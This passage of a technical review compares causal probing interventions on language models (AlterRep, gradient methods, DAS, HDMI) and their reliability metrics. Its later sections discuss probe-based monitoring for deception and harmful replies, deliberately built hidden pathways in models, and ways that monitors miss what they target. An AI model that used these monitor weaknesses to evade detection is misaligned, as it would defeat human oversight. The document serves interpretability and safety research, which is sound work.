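All the classifiers assign h⁺ to one value of the property and h⁻ to the other. The number α sets the strength. With α = 1, the toy state becomes

h⁻ = (0.8, −0.6) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.4, −2.2)

This is the mirror image of (2, 1) across the probe's boundary. Its score is −2.0, so the probe now outputs "singular" as confidently as it output "plural" before. The gap between "runs" and "run" is 0.32 − 1.32 = −1.0, so the model still writes "run".

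The result would be different if the model did use this direction. Suppose the gap between "run" and "runs" were the first number in the state. Removal would lower the gap from 2 to 0.8, which weakens the preference for "run" without reversing it. The flip would lower the gap from 2 to −0.4, so the model would prefer "runs".

Ravfogel and colleagues used eight directions and α = 4, and they report similar trends for other values of α. An α of 4 would push the toy state much further, to (−4, −7) with a score of −8. Canby and colleagues got their best results on BERT's last layer with α = 0.1, which would barely move the toy state across the boundary. The size of the change also depends on the original score. If a state's score starts at 0.01, even α = 4 moves it only to −0.04.

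AlterRep depends on what its classifiers learned, so the training sentences have to separate the property from features that usually occur with it. Ravfogel and colleagues paired sentences such as "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". The word "book" is inside a relative clause only in the first sentence, so a classifier cannot succeed by recognising the word. All the verbs were in the past tense, where most English verbs have the same form for singular and plural. Otherwise the classifiers might have learned verb agreement, which the experiment was going to measure. They also repeated the intervention with ten random sets of directions as a control.

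In BERT-base, shifting hidden states along directions learned from one type of relative clause also changed the predicted verb in sentences with other types. A classifier that had only learned the wording of its training sentences would be unlikely to produce this result, which suggests that BERT represents relative clauses as a general category.

### Following a probe's gradient

INLP, RLACE and AlterRep all assume that a property is encoded linearly, which may not always hold. When Elazar and colleagues used INLP to delete a property from BERT's early layers, later layers could often recover it. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) suggests this is probably because BERT also encodes the property nonlinearly, in a form that INLP does not remove.

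Gradient-based interventions work with any probe for which one can calculate a gradient, including a neural network. The experimenter trains the probe as usual, freezes its weights, and then uses the gradient to change the hidden state so that the probe's output moves toward a chosen target. The technique comes from adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image so that a classifier mislabels it.

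The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step:

h′ = h − ε · sign(∇L)

L is the probe's loss when the label is the target value, and its gradient, ∇L, shows how the loss changes with each number in h. Every number moves by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction lowers the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one, which helps when the probe's boundary is curved. If a number moves more than ε from its original value, PGD resets it to the limit. Canby and colleagues used 40 steps.

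In the toy example, the target is "singular" and the gradient is 0.88 × (0.6, 0.8). Both components are positive, so FGSM with ε = 2 subtracts 2 from each component of the state, giving (0, −1). The probe's score becomes −0.8, and the probe outputs "singular". The gap between "runs" and "run" also moves from −1.0 to −0.6, even though the model does not use the direction that the probe reads. With ε = 6, the state becomes (−4, −5), the gap becomes 0.2 and the model writes "runs", which would lead an experimenter to conclude wrongly that the model had been using grammatical number.

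The error arises because FGSM changes every number by the same amount, so the state moves along (1, 1) instead of the probe's direction, (0.6, 0.8). Limiting the total length of the move instead of the change in each number avoids the problem here, because the best move is then straight along w. Moving four units along w gives (−0.4, −2.2), the same state that AlterRep produces. With a curved boundary, however, even this limit does not guarantee that the move affects only the target property.

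Khorasani and colleagues raise a more general objection that also applies to AlterRep. The boundary a probe learns may not be the one the language model uses. A gradient-based intervention changes the probe's output but may not change the property itself.

The main advantage of this intervention is its flexibility, since it can be run against both linear and nonlinear probes. Davies and colleagues suggest trying both. If the effects on the model are similar, the property is probably encoded linearly. They also used the method to test whether BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, rely on the right information for 14 kinds of word relation. In "A laser is a [MASK] which creates coherent light", the answer "device" depends on what kind of thing a laser is. If the model relies on the right information, altering that relation in the hidden state should change its answer, while altering the other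 13 relations, such as what something is part of, should not.

### Copying a value from another input

An interchange intervention uses no probe. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, a base and a source, and copies part of the source's hidden state into the base's. Copying the whole state, known as activation patching, would also carry over everything else that the state encodes about the source. Distributed alignment search (DAS), from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns which part to copy. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, write the altered state as

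r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

The rows of Q are directions of length 1, at right angles to one another. QᵀQ picks out the part of a state that lies along those directions, and I − QᵀQ picks out the rest. Suppose Q has the single row (0.6, 0.8), the base is "The cats" with state (2, 1), and the source is "The dog" with state (−1, −0.5), which the probe scores at −1.0. Then

r_new = (0.8, −0.6) + (−0.6, −0.8) = (0.2, −1.4)

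The new state has the source's score of −1.0. AlterRep would have flipped the original score to −2.0, which may not match any singular subject the model has processed. In DAS, the copied part always comes from a real input, but its combination with the rest of the original state may still be unusual.

Learning Q requires a hypothesis about how the model does the task. For verb agreement, it might be that the verb form depends on the number of the subject. The hypothesis predicts what should happen after each swap. If the base is "The cats" and the source is "The dog", the model should continue the base with "runs". Training then goes as follows:

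1. Run the model on both inputs and store the two hidden states.
2. Combine them with the current Q, put the result into the base run and finish the forward pass.
3. Calculate the loss, −log of the probability that the model gives to the predicted output.
4. Adjust Q to lower the loss, keep the language model frozen, and repeat with other pairs.

A probe finds a direction from which the property is easy to read, whereas DAS looks for directions along which a swap changes the output. In the toy example, swapping along (0.6, 0.8) leaves the gap at −1.0. The model still writes "run" and the loss stays high, so training would have to look for a different Q. If training found no Q that worked, that would be evidence that the model does not use number at that layer and token.

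A hypothesis can also contain several steps. In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The hypothesis is that the model checks each bound separately and answers "yes" if the price passes both checks. For example, a base with bounds of 5 and 10 and a price of 12 fails the upper check, while a source with bounds of 3 and 9 and a price of 7 passes it. Copying only the result of the upper check from the source to the base should change the base's answer from "no" to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of test pairs for which the model gives the predicted output.

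The number of rows in Q can also vary. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trains separately with different numbers of rows and keeps the best, while *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number along with the directions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general method that replaces the rotation of the hidden state with any learnable invertible function, so the parts to swap need not lie along straight directions.

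High accuracy does not prove that the copied part represents the variable in the hypothesis. The original DAS study found a perfect match for lexical entailment, where one word implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". But the matching part could be split into pieces that encoded the identity of the words, so the network may not have stored entailment itself, even though swapping that part had the right effect. The matching part for a simpler task, judging whether two things are equal, could not be split this way.

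Canby and colleagues say that causal probing has the advantage of not needing minimal pairs, which are inputs that differ only in the property under study, whereas interchange methods train on them. However, Huang and colleagues train DAS, an interchange method, on randomly sampled pairs. DAS does need a rule that predicts the output after a swap. This rule is easy to write for verb agreement or price bounds, but much harder for a vague property such as harmful intent.

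### Following the model's own output scores

Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI), which Khorasani and colleagues introduced in May 2026, changes the hidden state to increase the margin between two possible next words, which is the target word's score minus the source word's. The experimenter chooses both words. The source is the word the model currently prefers, and the target is the word that would be right if the property had its other value. For "The cats", the source is "run" and the target is "runs". HDMI needs neither a probe nor a source input.

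In the final layer, a word's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state plus a constant, and each word has its own row of weights. The gradient of the margin is therefore just the difference between two rows that the model already stores:

∇ margin = w_target − w_source

HDMI repeatedly adds this gradient, multiplied by a step size, to the hidden state. Khorasani and colleagues use 30 steps with a step size of 1. In the final layer, the gradient is the same at every step, so the 30 steps are equivalent to adding 30 × (w_target − w_source) once. In earlier layers, the gradient depends on the state, and each step requires a backward calculation through the layers above. When the source or target can be any of several words, such as "is" and "was" for one and "are" and "were" for the other, HDMI adds up the scores on each side.

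A change that raises the target's score can raise the source's even more, because words with similar meanings often have similar weights. Suppose the target's row is (1, 0) and the source's is (2, 0). Moving the state one unit along the target's row raises the target's score by 1 and the source's by 2, so the target falls further behind. Moving it one unit along the difference between the target's row and the source's, (−1, 0), lowers the target's score by 1 and the source's by 2, so the target gains on the source even though its own score drops.

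Khorasani and colleagues prove the general case for the final layer. If d is the target word's row minus the source word's row, a move of length ε can increase the margin by at most ε‖d‖, where ‖d‖ is the length of d. Raising only the target changes the margin by ε‖d‖ cos φ, where φ is the angle between d and the target's row, so the margin shrinks when φ exceeds 90 degrees. In a test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, leaving out the source word lowered completeness from 0.94 to 0.74 but hardly changed selectivity.

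HDMI's results need a different interpretation from those of a probe-based intervention, because HDMI can change the model's verb without changing the probe's output. In the toy example, w_target − w_source is (−0.8, 0.6), and two steps of size 1 in this direction change the state from (2, 1) to (0.4, 2.2). The gap rises from −1.0 to 1.0, so the model writes "runs". The probe's score is still 2.0, so it still outputs "plural".

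A changed output is no evidence that the model uses the property, because HDMI is designed to find whatever changes the output. Khorasani and colleagues instead judge the intervention by whether separate probes, trained on unaltered states, then detect the property's new value. HDMI also works only if the property affects the choice of the next word. Grammatical number does, but a property that emerges only over a whole reply has no obvious pair of words to compare.

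### What each method needs

| Method | Before the experiment | For each altered state |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | Labelled hidden states; one linear classifier per round | One multiplication by a stored matrix |
| RLACE | Labelled hidden states; alternating training of a classifier and a projection | One multiplication by a stored matrix |
| AlterRep | The classifiers from INLP; a strength α | One score and one rescaling per direction |
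| FGSM or PGD | Labelled hidden states; a probe with a gradient; a limit ε | One gradient of the probe for FGSM, dozens for PGD |
| DAS | Pairs of inputs with predicted outputs; training through the language model's upper layers | A hidden state from a source input |
| HDMI | A source word and a target word; no training | A difference between stored rows in the final layer; a backward calculation per step in earlier layers |

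Computing h′ usually takes less computation than measuring its effect, because comparing the model's output with and without the intervention requires running every layer above the altered one a second time. For BERT-base, multiplying the hidden state by a full projection matrix takes 768 × 768, or about 590,000, multiplications. Subtracting the hidden state's components along eight stored directions, one by one, gives the same result with about 12,000.

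## How cleanly do the alterations work?

A change in a model's output is weak evidence that the model uses a property unless the alteration changed that property and left the others alone. In the sentence "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door", BERT should predict "locks". If an experimenter alters the hidden state to make the subject plural and BERT switches to "lock", the reason may be that BERT uses the subject's number. But the alteration may also have disturbed the information about "keys", or damaged the state so badly that BERT's prediction was arbitrary. If BERT still predicts "locks", the alteration may have failed. The output alone can't distinguish these cases, so Canby and colleagues also check the altered hidden state.

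### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

The check uses validation probes, which are classifiers that play no part in making the alteration. One predicts the property the experimenter meant to change, here the grammatical number of "boy". Another predicts a property that should stay the same, here the grammatical number of "keys". Both are trained only on unaltered hidden states, from sentences that were not used to train the probes that guide the alteration.

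Completeness compares the validation probe's probabilities after the alteration, P̂, with those that a perfect alteration would produce, P*:

completeness = 1 − δ(P̂, P*)

δ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. A perfect switch to plural would give plural a probability of 1. If the probe gives plural 0.85 and singular 0.15, the distance from that is 0.15 and completeness is 0.85.

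Concept removal has a different goal, because the probe should end up with no preference among the k possible values:

completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) × δ(P̂, P*)

The factor of 2 makes completeness run from 0 to 1. If the probe still assigns singular a probability of 0.85 after removal, the distance from an even split is 0.35, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.30.

Selectivity compares the probabilities for the other property before and after the alteration:

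selectivity = 1 − δ(P_after, P_before) / m

where m is the largest distance possible from the starting probabilities. Suppose the probe for "keys" gave plural 0.9 before the alteration and gives it 0.6 afterwards. The distance is 0.3, m is 0.9, and selectivity is 0.67.

Stronger alterations generally raise completeness and lower selectivity. An experimenter who changes nothing gets perfect selectivity and almost no completeness, which an ordinary average would score at about 0.5. Canby and colleagues therefore define reliability as the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. For AlterRep, which scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.716 for selectivity in BERT's final layer, it is

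2 × 1.00 × 0.716 / (1.00 + 0.716) = 0.83

### The test on BERT

Canby and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences in which BERT had to choose between the singular and plural form of a verb. They trained the validation probes on 40% of the sentences, trained the probes used for the alterations on another 40%, and tested on the remaining 20%, about 305,000 sentences. Only about 50,000 of these had a second noun, like "keys", just before the verb, so they could measure selectivity only on those.

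The researchers made the grammatical numbers of the two nouns independent in the validation probes' training data, so that a probe for one could not rely on the other. They left the natural correlation in the other probes' training data, because experimenters often can't remove it in practice. In the final layer, the validation probes were 99.4% accurate for the subject and 88.4% for the second noun.

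The table gives the final-layer scores, with each method at its most reliable strength. AutoAttack combines several adversarial attacks on a probe.

| Method | Kind of alteration | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear switch | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Gradient-based switch | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Gradient-based switch | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
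| PGD | Gradient-based switch | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Before any alteration, BERT chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time. AlterRep reduced this to nearly zero at most strengths, which is the expected result of a successful switch if BERT uses the subject's number to choose the verb. The gradient methods could also reduce it to nearly zero, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable settings, where selectivity was much lower.

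More reliable methods generally had larger effects on BERT's predictions, which Canby and colleagues take as support for their measure. But part of this follows from what the methods are meant to do, because a perfect switch would make BERT predict the wrong form every time, while a perfect removal would only reduce its accuracy to chance.

AlterRep was the most reliable method only in layers 10 to 12. The gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and two of them, FGSM and PGD, achieved the best overall balance of completeness and selectivity in layer 4. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number nonlinearly in the earlier layers and more linearly towards the end, where the information has to be in a form usable for computing the output scores. Where a linear change is enough, a more flexible method mostly adds damage. Experimenters who have validated a method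 in the final layer therefore still need to validate it in the middle layers.

### Why removal scored worse than switching

INLP and AlterRep used the same classifiers, but INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and AlterRep scored 1.00. Canby and colleagues argue that switching a subject's number, as AlterRep does, produces a state resembling one the model could have met, because "boys" can replace "boy". INLP removes the number instead, and since no English sentence has a subject without number, the validation probe was never trained on anything like the resulting state. They conclude that the low scores probably reflect a problem with removal itself, rather than with INLP or RLACE in particular.

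But if the probe can't interpret such states, its low score is also only weak evidence that they still encode number. A completeness of 0.33 means the probe gave one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average. Some of that confidence may come from the probe's training data, in which roughly 70% of subjects were singular. If the probe predicted singular with 70% probability whenever it found no information about number, even a perfect removal would have a completeness of only 0.60.

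The scores also depend on the type of validation probe. INLP and RLACE delete what a linear classifier can find, but the scores in the table come from small neural networks, which can find more. With linear validation probes, both removal methods scored higher on completeness and lower on selectivity, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* reports that, on BERT, Mean Projection and LEACE prevent a linear probe from detecting a property about as well as INLP does, but disturb the model far less. Canby and colleagues tested neither method, so their results show that INLP and RLACE work poorly, but not how well other removal methods work.

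### When the probe finds the wrong direction

An older criticism is that the probe guiding the alteration can rely on a property that is correlated with the target property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that this can happen even when the target property alone would let the probe classify every example correctly.

Suppose, for example, that a hidden state has two numbers, the first for a person's profession and the second for gender. The training data has women at (1, 1) and (−1, 3) and men at (−1, −1) and (1, −3). The second number alone separates women from men, and the closest states are 1 unit from the boundary. A probe that weights both numbers equally also separates them, and every state is 1.41 units from its boundary. The proof covers probes that maximise the distance to the closest examples, as logistic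 regression also tends to do with enough training. Such a probe would weight both numbers equally here.

Deleting that direction changes a woman's state from (1, 3) to (−1, 1), which reverses the sign of the number for profession. A classifier that used only profession would now give the wrong answer, and someone running an amnesic probing experiment would wrongly conclude that the classifier had been using gender.

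Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in real classifiers built on RoBERTa. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicted another, and the property to remove was the presence of negation words such as "never". They trained it on examples that all had the same value for negation, so it had no reason to rely on negation and should not have been affected by its removal. But when negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP, repeated rounds eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. On two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60%.

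Stopping INLP as soon as accuracy drops does not solve the problem. In a synthetic dataset where the two labels matched in 80% of examples, the classifier relied on the unwanted property more at that point than before INLP began.

Canby and colleagues reply that earlier critics had shown these failures only for linear removal, and only in work on preventing a model from being retrained to use a property. Causal probing is used to study what an existing model already does. The point about retraining doesn't fit Kumar and colleagues' main experiments well, because they kept the classifier frozen while INLP ran. The point about linear removal is stronger, because the switching methods were more reliable than removal in nearly every layer of BERT.

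In the final layer, though, that advantage came entirely from completeness. Kumar and colleagues' main complaint is damage to other information, which selectivity measures. AlterRep's selectivity was slightly worse than INLP's (0.72 against 0.78), and the gradient methods scored 0.40 or less. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every method based on a probe will fail in similar ways, and these scores do not refute this. Barez and colleagues still list amnesic probing among the ways to test whether a model uses a property. Anyone who uses amnesic probing should first try the removal on a classifier known not to use the property, as Kumar and colleagues recommend.

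### Can the validation probes be trusted?

A validation probe, like the probe used for an alteration, can rely on a correlated property, and its accuracy may not reveal this. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, studied this problem in ordinary activation probes by editing the input text instead of the hidden states. In one test, linear probes on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B predicted whether a restaurant review was positive about the service. In 90% of the training reviews, opinions of the service and the food matched.

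Klein then used versions of the reviews in which people had changed only the opinion of the food. Among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, the change moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the average gap between reviews with good and bad service. When opinions of food and service were independent in the training data, the average shift mostly disappeared, but individual scores still moved up or down by about 25% of the gap in a typical probe.

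These results support Canby and colleagues' decision to make the two nouns independent in their validation data. They also suggest that, even with this independence, a probe for one property can still contain traces of another.

Altered hidden states may also not resemble any state that an input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that this can happen even when every number in the altered state comes from a real state. Suppose the natural states of some class fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 units from the centre. The paper also reports unnatural states in tests of three common techniques, including DAS.

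Some of these departures are harmless because the unusual part does not affect later layers. Others, which the paper calls "pernicious," activate a pathway that the model does not use on ordinary inputs. The model may then give the predicted answer for a reason unrelated to how it normally works. A validation probe checks only the altered state, so it can miss what happens in later layers.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect when an intervention works through a pathway that ordinary prompts leave inactive. They built hidden pathways into four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, using subject-verb agreement and the choice between "he" and "she" as tasks. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, but an unnatural hidden state could activate them. Liu and Chen could tell which interventions had depended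 on the pathways by switching them off.

An altered state's distance from its natural neighbours did not identify the misleading successes. On the pronoun task, the AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine successes were.

Liu and Chen got better results with a test on the later layers. They reran the model while holding each later neuron within its usual range for the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. The test's AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when a pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. When only the combination of neurons was unusual, it was 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models.

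Tests with built-in pathways show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for subject-verb agreement, but Liu and Chen made this case deliberately difficult by barring DAS from the directions that carry most of the normal signal and applying it at the final token. Checking neuron ranges can also miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its range. These experiments did not include AlterRep or the gradient-based methods, so their rates are unknown.

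### HDMI on newer models

The BERT scores are mainly of historical interest to anyone working with a chat model. In 2026, Khorasani and colleagues applied the same three measures to two models that write running text: Llama-3-8B-Instruct from Meta and Pythia-70M, a very small research model. They compared HDMI, which follows the model's own word scores, with three probe-based methods. These are the results for the Wikipedia agreement sentences:

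| Model | Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| | AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| | PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| | FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-70M | HDMI | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| | FGSM | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| | PGD | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| | AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

A supplementary table gives different figures for PGD on Pythia-70M. They are identical to the Llama figures, so they may be a copying error.

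HDMI has the best reliability on both models, but the comparison with the gradient methods may not be fair. Khorasani and colleagues list only three limits on the size of the change for FGSM and PGD (0.5, 1 and 10), whereas Canby and colleagues tried 29 values and got their best results at 0.112. The right limit depends on the model, so the three limits weren't necessarily too large, but a finer search might have improved the gradient methods' results.

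A more serious concern is that these tests altered the final layer by default. In that layer, the subject's grammatical number is almost the same information as the verb form the model is about to write. When HDMI raises the score of a plural verb, the validation probe may output "plural" for that reason alone. High completeness in the final layer is therefore weaker evidence that HDMI changed the model's representation of the subject than the same score in a middle layer.

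The results were less uniform on CausalGym, a collection of grammar tests in which paired sentences differ in one property. HDMI matched or beat the other methods on most tests, but not all. In one test on Llama, with sentences where a word such as "who" stands for a missing subject, HDMI's selectivity was only 0.47. Its reliability was 0.63, compared with 0.96 for FGSM.

The selectivity scores for CausalGym should be read with caution because the property meant to stay the same was the type of the most recent preposition. On some tests, every method scored a perfect 1.00 for selectivity, probably because those sentences had few or no prepositions to vary.

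### From grammar to deception

The definitions of completeness and selectivity apply to any property for which an accurate validation probe exists. Grammatical number is an unusually easy case because it has two values, its labels are rarely disputed, and a rule of English determines which verb form should follow. None of this holds for deception. The earlier lie-detection probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested all failed at least one of three basic checks. A validation probe with the same faults could indicate a complete switch from "honest" to "deceptive" when the alteration had only changed how likely the answer seemed.

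Selectivity is also harder to establish, because it covers only the properties that researchers measure. The BERT study measured one, whether a second noun was singular or plural. An alteration aimed at deception could also affect role-play, obedience, confidence or the topic of the conversation, and each would need its own validation probe. Canby and colleagues could make their two properties independent by discarding sentences from a very large collection, but few collections of deceptive replies are large enough for that.

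Klein's experiment on toxic comments is closer to a monitor's task. Klein trained ordinary activation probes on data in which toxicity was strongly correlated with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people. The most accurate probes tended to rank harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither.

Klein also tried to change only the group that a comment mentioned, for example by swapping "Muslim" for "Christian", and used two language models to check whether each edit left everything else the same, including the toxicity. Both models accepted only 13% of the swaps in one direction and 29% in the other, mostly because changing the group also changed what the comment claimed. Even a person editing the text may be unable to change such a property and keep the rest fixed, so it is unclear what a perfectly selective change to the hidden state would be.

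## Does causal testing make a probe a better warning signal?

A property such as deception is hard to alter cleanly, but a monitor may work without such changes. A falling barometer warns of a storm, even though holding its needle still would not prevent the storm. Similarly, a feature of the hidden states can predict harmful replies even if no later layer uses it. The case for causal testing therefore depends on whether it makes the warning more accurate, especially on inputs unlike the probe's training data.

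### Symptoms and causes

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives a small example of a sparse-autoencoder feature that distinguished prompts in which a particular name played a certain grammatical role from prompts without the name. Its AUROC stayed at 1.00 on new content and on reworded prompts, but deleting the feature affected the model's output less when the prompts were reworded. The feature was therefore reliable enough for monitoring, but much less reliable for suppressing the name.

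Some monitors may need a feature that the output ignores. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) hypothesise that a language model represents its input faithfully even when bias, flattery or a hidden trigger distorts its reply. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", their probes aim to recover both facts from the hidden states. If the model then wrote that Laura was the nurse, the mismatch would be the warning. A causal test on that reply might lead a researcher to reject the probe, because the reply did not depend on the fact the probe detected.

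The usual argument for causal features is that probes for them stay accurate under distribution shift, when the data a probe is used on differs from its training data. Suppose a model writes a harmful reply exactly when its hidden state encodes a property C, and another property, S, agrees with C in 95% of the training conversations. A probe for S then predicts harmful replies with 95% accuracy. If users start writing about other subjects, the agreement might drop to 60%, and the probe's accuracy would drop with it. A probe for C would still be right every time, as long as the model still used C in the same way.

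That condition can fail, because a model may be able to produce the same output in several ways. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) reports that amplifying certain "toxic vectors" inside a model made its text more toxic, but suppressing them had little effect. Even with some of the vectors suppressed, the rest could combine to produce toxic text. A probe for one of these vectors would detect a real cause of toxicity but could miss toxic text that the others produced.

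### Predicting whether an answer is right

Huang and colleagues compared how well causal and ordinary features predict whether a language model's answer is correct, using only the model's hidden states or output probabilities. For each of five tasks, they hypothesized that the model computes a particular variable on the way to its answer, then used DAS to locate that variable in the hidden state.

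| Task | What the model must do | Variable | Shifted inputs | Model's accuracy, ordinary to shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag | Judge whether a price lies between two bounds | Result of each check | Another currency symbol; typos | 96% to 91%; 96% to 80% |
| IOI | Give the name that a short story mentions only once | Whether that name came first or second | Chinese names; reworded question | 98% to 83%; 98% to 71% |
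| RAVEL | Name a city's country | The country | Labels in another language; different example cities | 90% to 86%; 90% to 78% |
| MMLU | Answer a multiple-choice exam question | Position of the chosen option | "Alfa" and "Bravo" for A and B; an extra option reading "The correct answer is A" | 65% to 60%; 65% to 55% |
| UnlearnHP | Pretend not to recognise a passage from Harry Potter | Refusal | Longer passage; reworded prompt | 97% to 96%; 97% to 92% |

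Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Every test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Huang and colleagues trained the predictors and chose their settings using only ordinary inputs.

One baseline was the model's confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the tokens in its answer. Another was an ordinary activation probe on the last token of the prompt, trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. Huang and colleagues also trained this kind of probe in two other places, one where DAS had located the variable and one where, according to the hypothesis, the hidden state does not affect the answer.

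### Counterfactual simulation

Counterfactual simulation tests whether the variable's value in a new input is definite enough to control the answers to other inputs:

1. Use DAS on inputs that the model answers correctly, to find the part of the hidden state that holds the variable.
2. Run the model on the new input, note its answer and store that part of the state.
3. Insert the stored part into runs on several inputs that the model answers correctly.
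4. Count how often the new output is the one the hypothesis predicts.

Suppose the new input asks for Toronto's country and the model answers "Canada". The experimenter inserts the stored part into runs about Paris, Nairobi, Lima and Osaka. If all four answers change to "Canada", the score is 1, and the original answer is probably right. If only one changes, the score is 0.25, and the original answer is more likely to be wrong. In the story task, the stored part holds a position instead of a name, so inserting "first" should make each run answer with the first name in its own story.

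The reason for using several runs is that the rest of the hidden state also affects the output. If v is the variable's value and b is everything else in the state, the method estimates

P(y | v) = Σ P(y | v, b) P(b)

where y is the predicted answer and the sum is over the values of b. Each run supplies a different b while v stays the same, so a high average means that v controls the answer in many surroundings. Another version of the method averages the probabilities of the first few output tokens instead of counting answers. It needs no rule for extracting an answer from the text, but on ordinary PriceTag inputs it scored an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.91 for counting.

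The calculation never uses the right answer, so a model that had firmly learned the wrong country for Toronto could score as high as a model that had learned the right one. The method works only to the extent that mistakes leave the variable weak, missing or unclear.

### Value probing

Value probing uses the same part of the hidden state but does not insert it anywhere. After finding it with DAS, the researcher trains a linear classifier on correctly answered inputs to predict the variable's value, such as "first" or "second". On a new input, the score is the classifier's highest probability for any value:

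score = max P(V = v | h)

If the classifier gives "first" a probability of 0.97 and "second" 0.03, the score is 0.97. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the score is 0.55, and the method treats the model's answer as less trustworthy.

Value probing uses interventions beforehand to decide what the classifier should read. At run time, it only reads a hidden state, whereas counterfactual simulation needs extra runs for every new input. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers for training, which would be an advantage in monitoring for rare failures.

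### What the causal features added

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifted tests. Huang and colleagues report that it improved average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. That is a gain of about 0.14 if the figure is in percentage points, or about 0.10 if it is relative to the baselines' averages. In another RAVEL experiment, varying the country of the example cities reduced the model's accuracy from 89% to 72%. The AUROC of the model's confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.69, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed between 0.92 and 0.95.

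Value probing did much less well. The table gives the average AUROC of the methods that need no intervention on a new input:

| Method | Five ordinary tests | Ten shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its first tokens | 0.803 | 0.723 |
| Ordinary probe, last prompt token | 0.883 | 0.714 |
| Ordinary probe, place with no part in the answer | 0.735 | 0.684 |
| Ordinary probe, place found by DAS | 0.902 | 0.781 |
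| Value probing | 0.773 | 0.745 |

On shifted inputs, value probing beat the ordinary last-token probe by only 0.03, and on ordinary inputs it was 0.11 worse. Its results also varied widely: when the question about the story was reworded, it scored 0.81 while the last-token probe scored 0.44, which is worse than guessing. But on the two shifted country tests, it scored 0.69 and 0.65, compared with 0.81 and 0.86 for the last-token probe.

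The highest average came from an ordinary probe at the location DAS had found, so much of the benefit of causal testing may come from showing where to put the probe. Only three of the tasks provide evidence for this, because DAS located the variable at the last prompt token for the exam questions and Harry Potter passages, making the two probes nearly the same.

Part of the model's state can also control the answer without predicting whether it is right. Huang and colleagues found that features generally predicted correctness better as swaps became more successful, but only up to a point. Swaps in some early layers changed the answer reliably, yet the swapped features predicted correctness poorly. The researchers suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

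All these results concern correct answers rather than misconduct, which has no answer key. The Harry Potter task comes closest, because success means obeying an instruction to withhold information, but a model can fail it without any harmful aim. A model that competently carried out a harmful task might even get a high score from both methods, since both detect signs that a familiar mechanism is working normally.

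### A second test, on computer code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) applied both methods to code. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b wrote programs and then answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each program was correct. The predictors estimated whether this answer was right. Campos and colleagues trained them on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on new problems in all three.

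| Method | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Value probing | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

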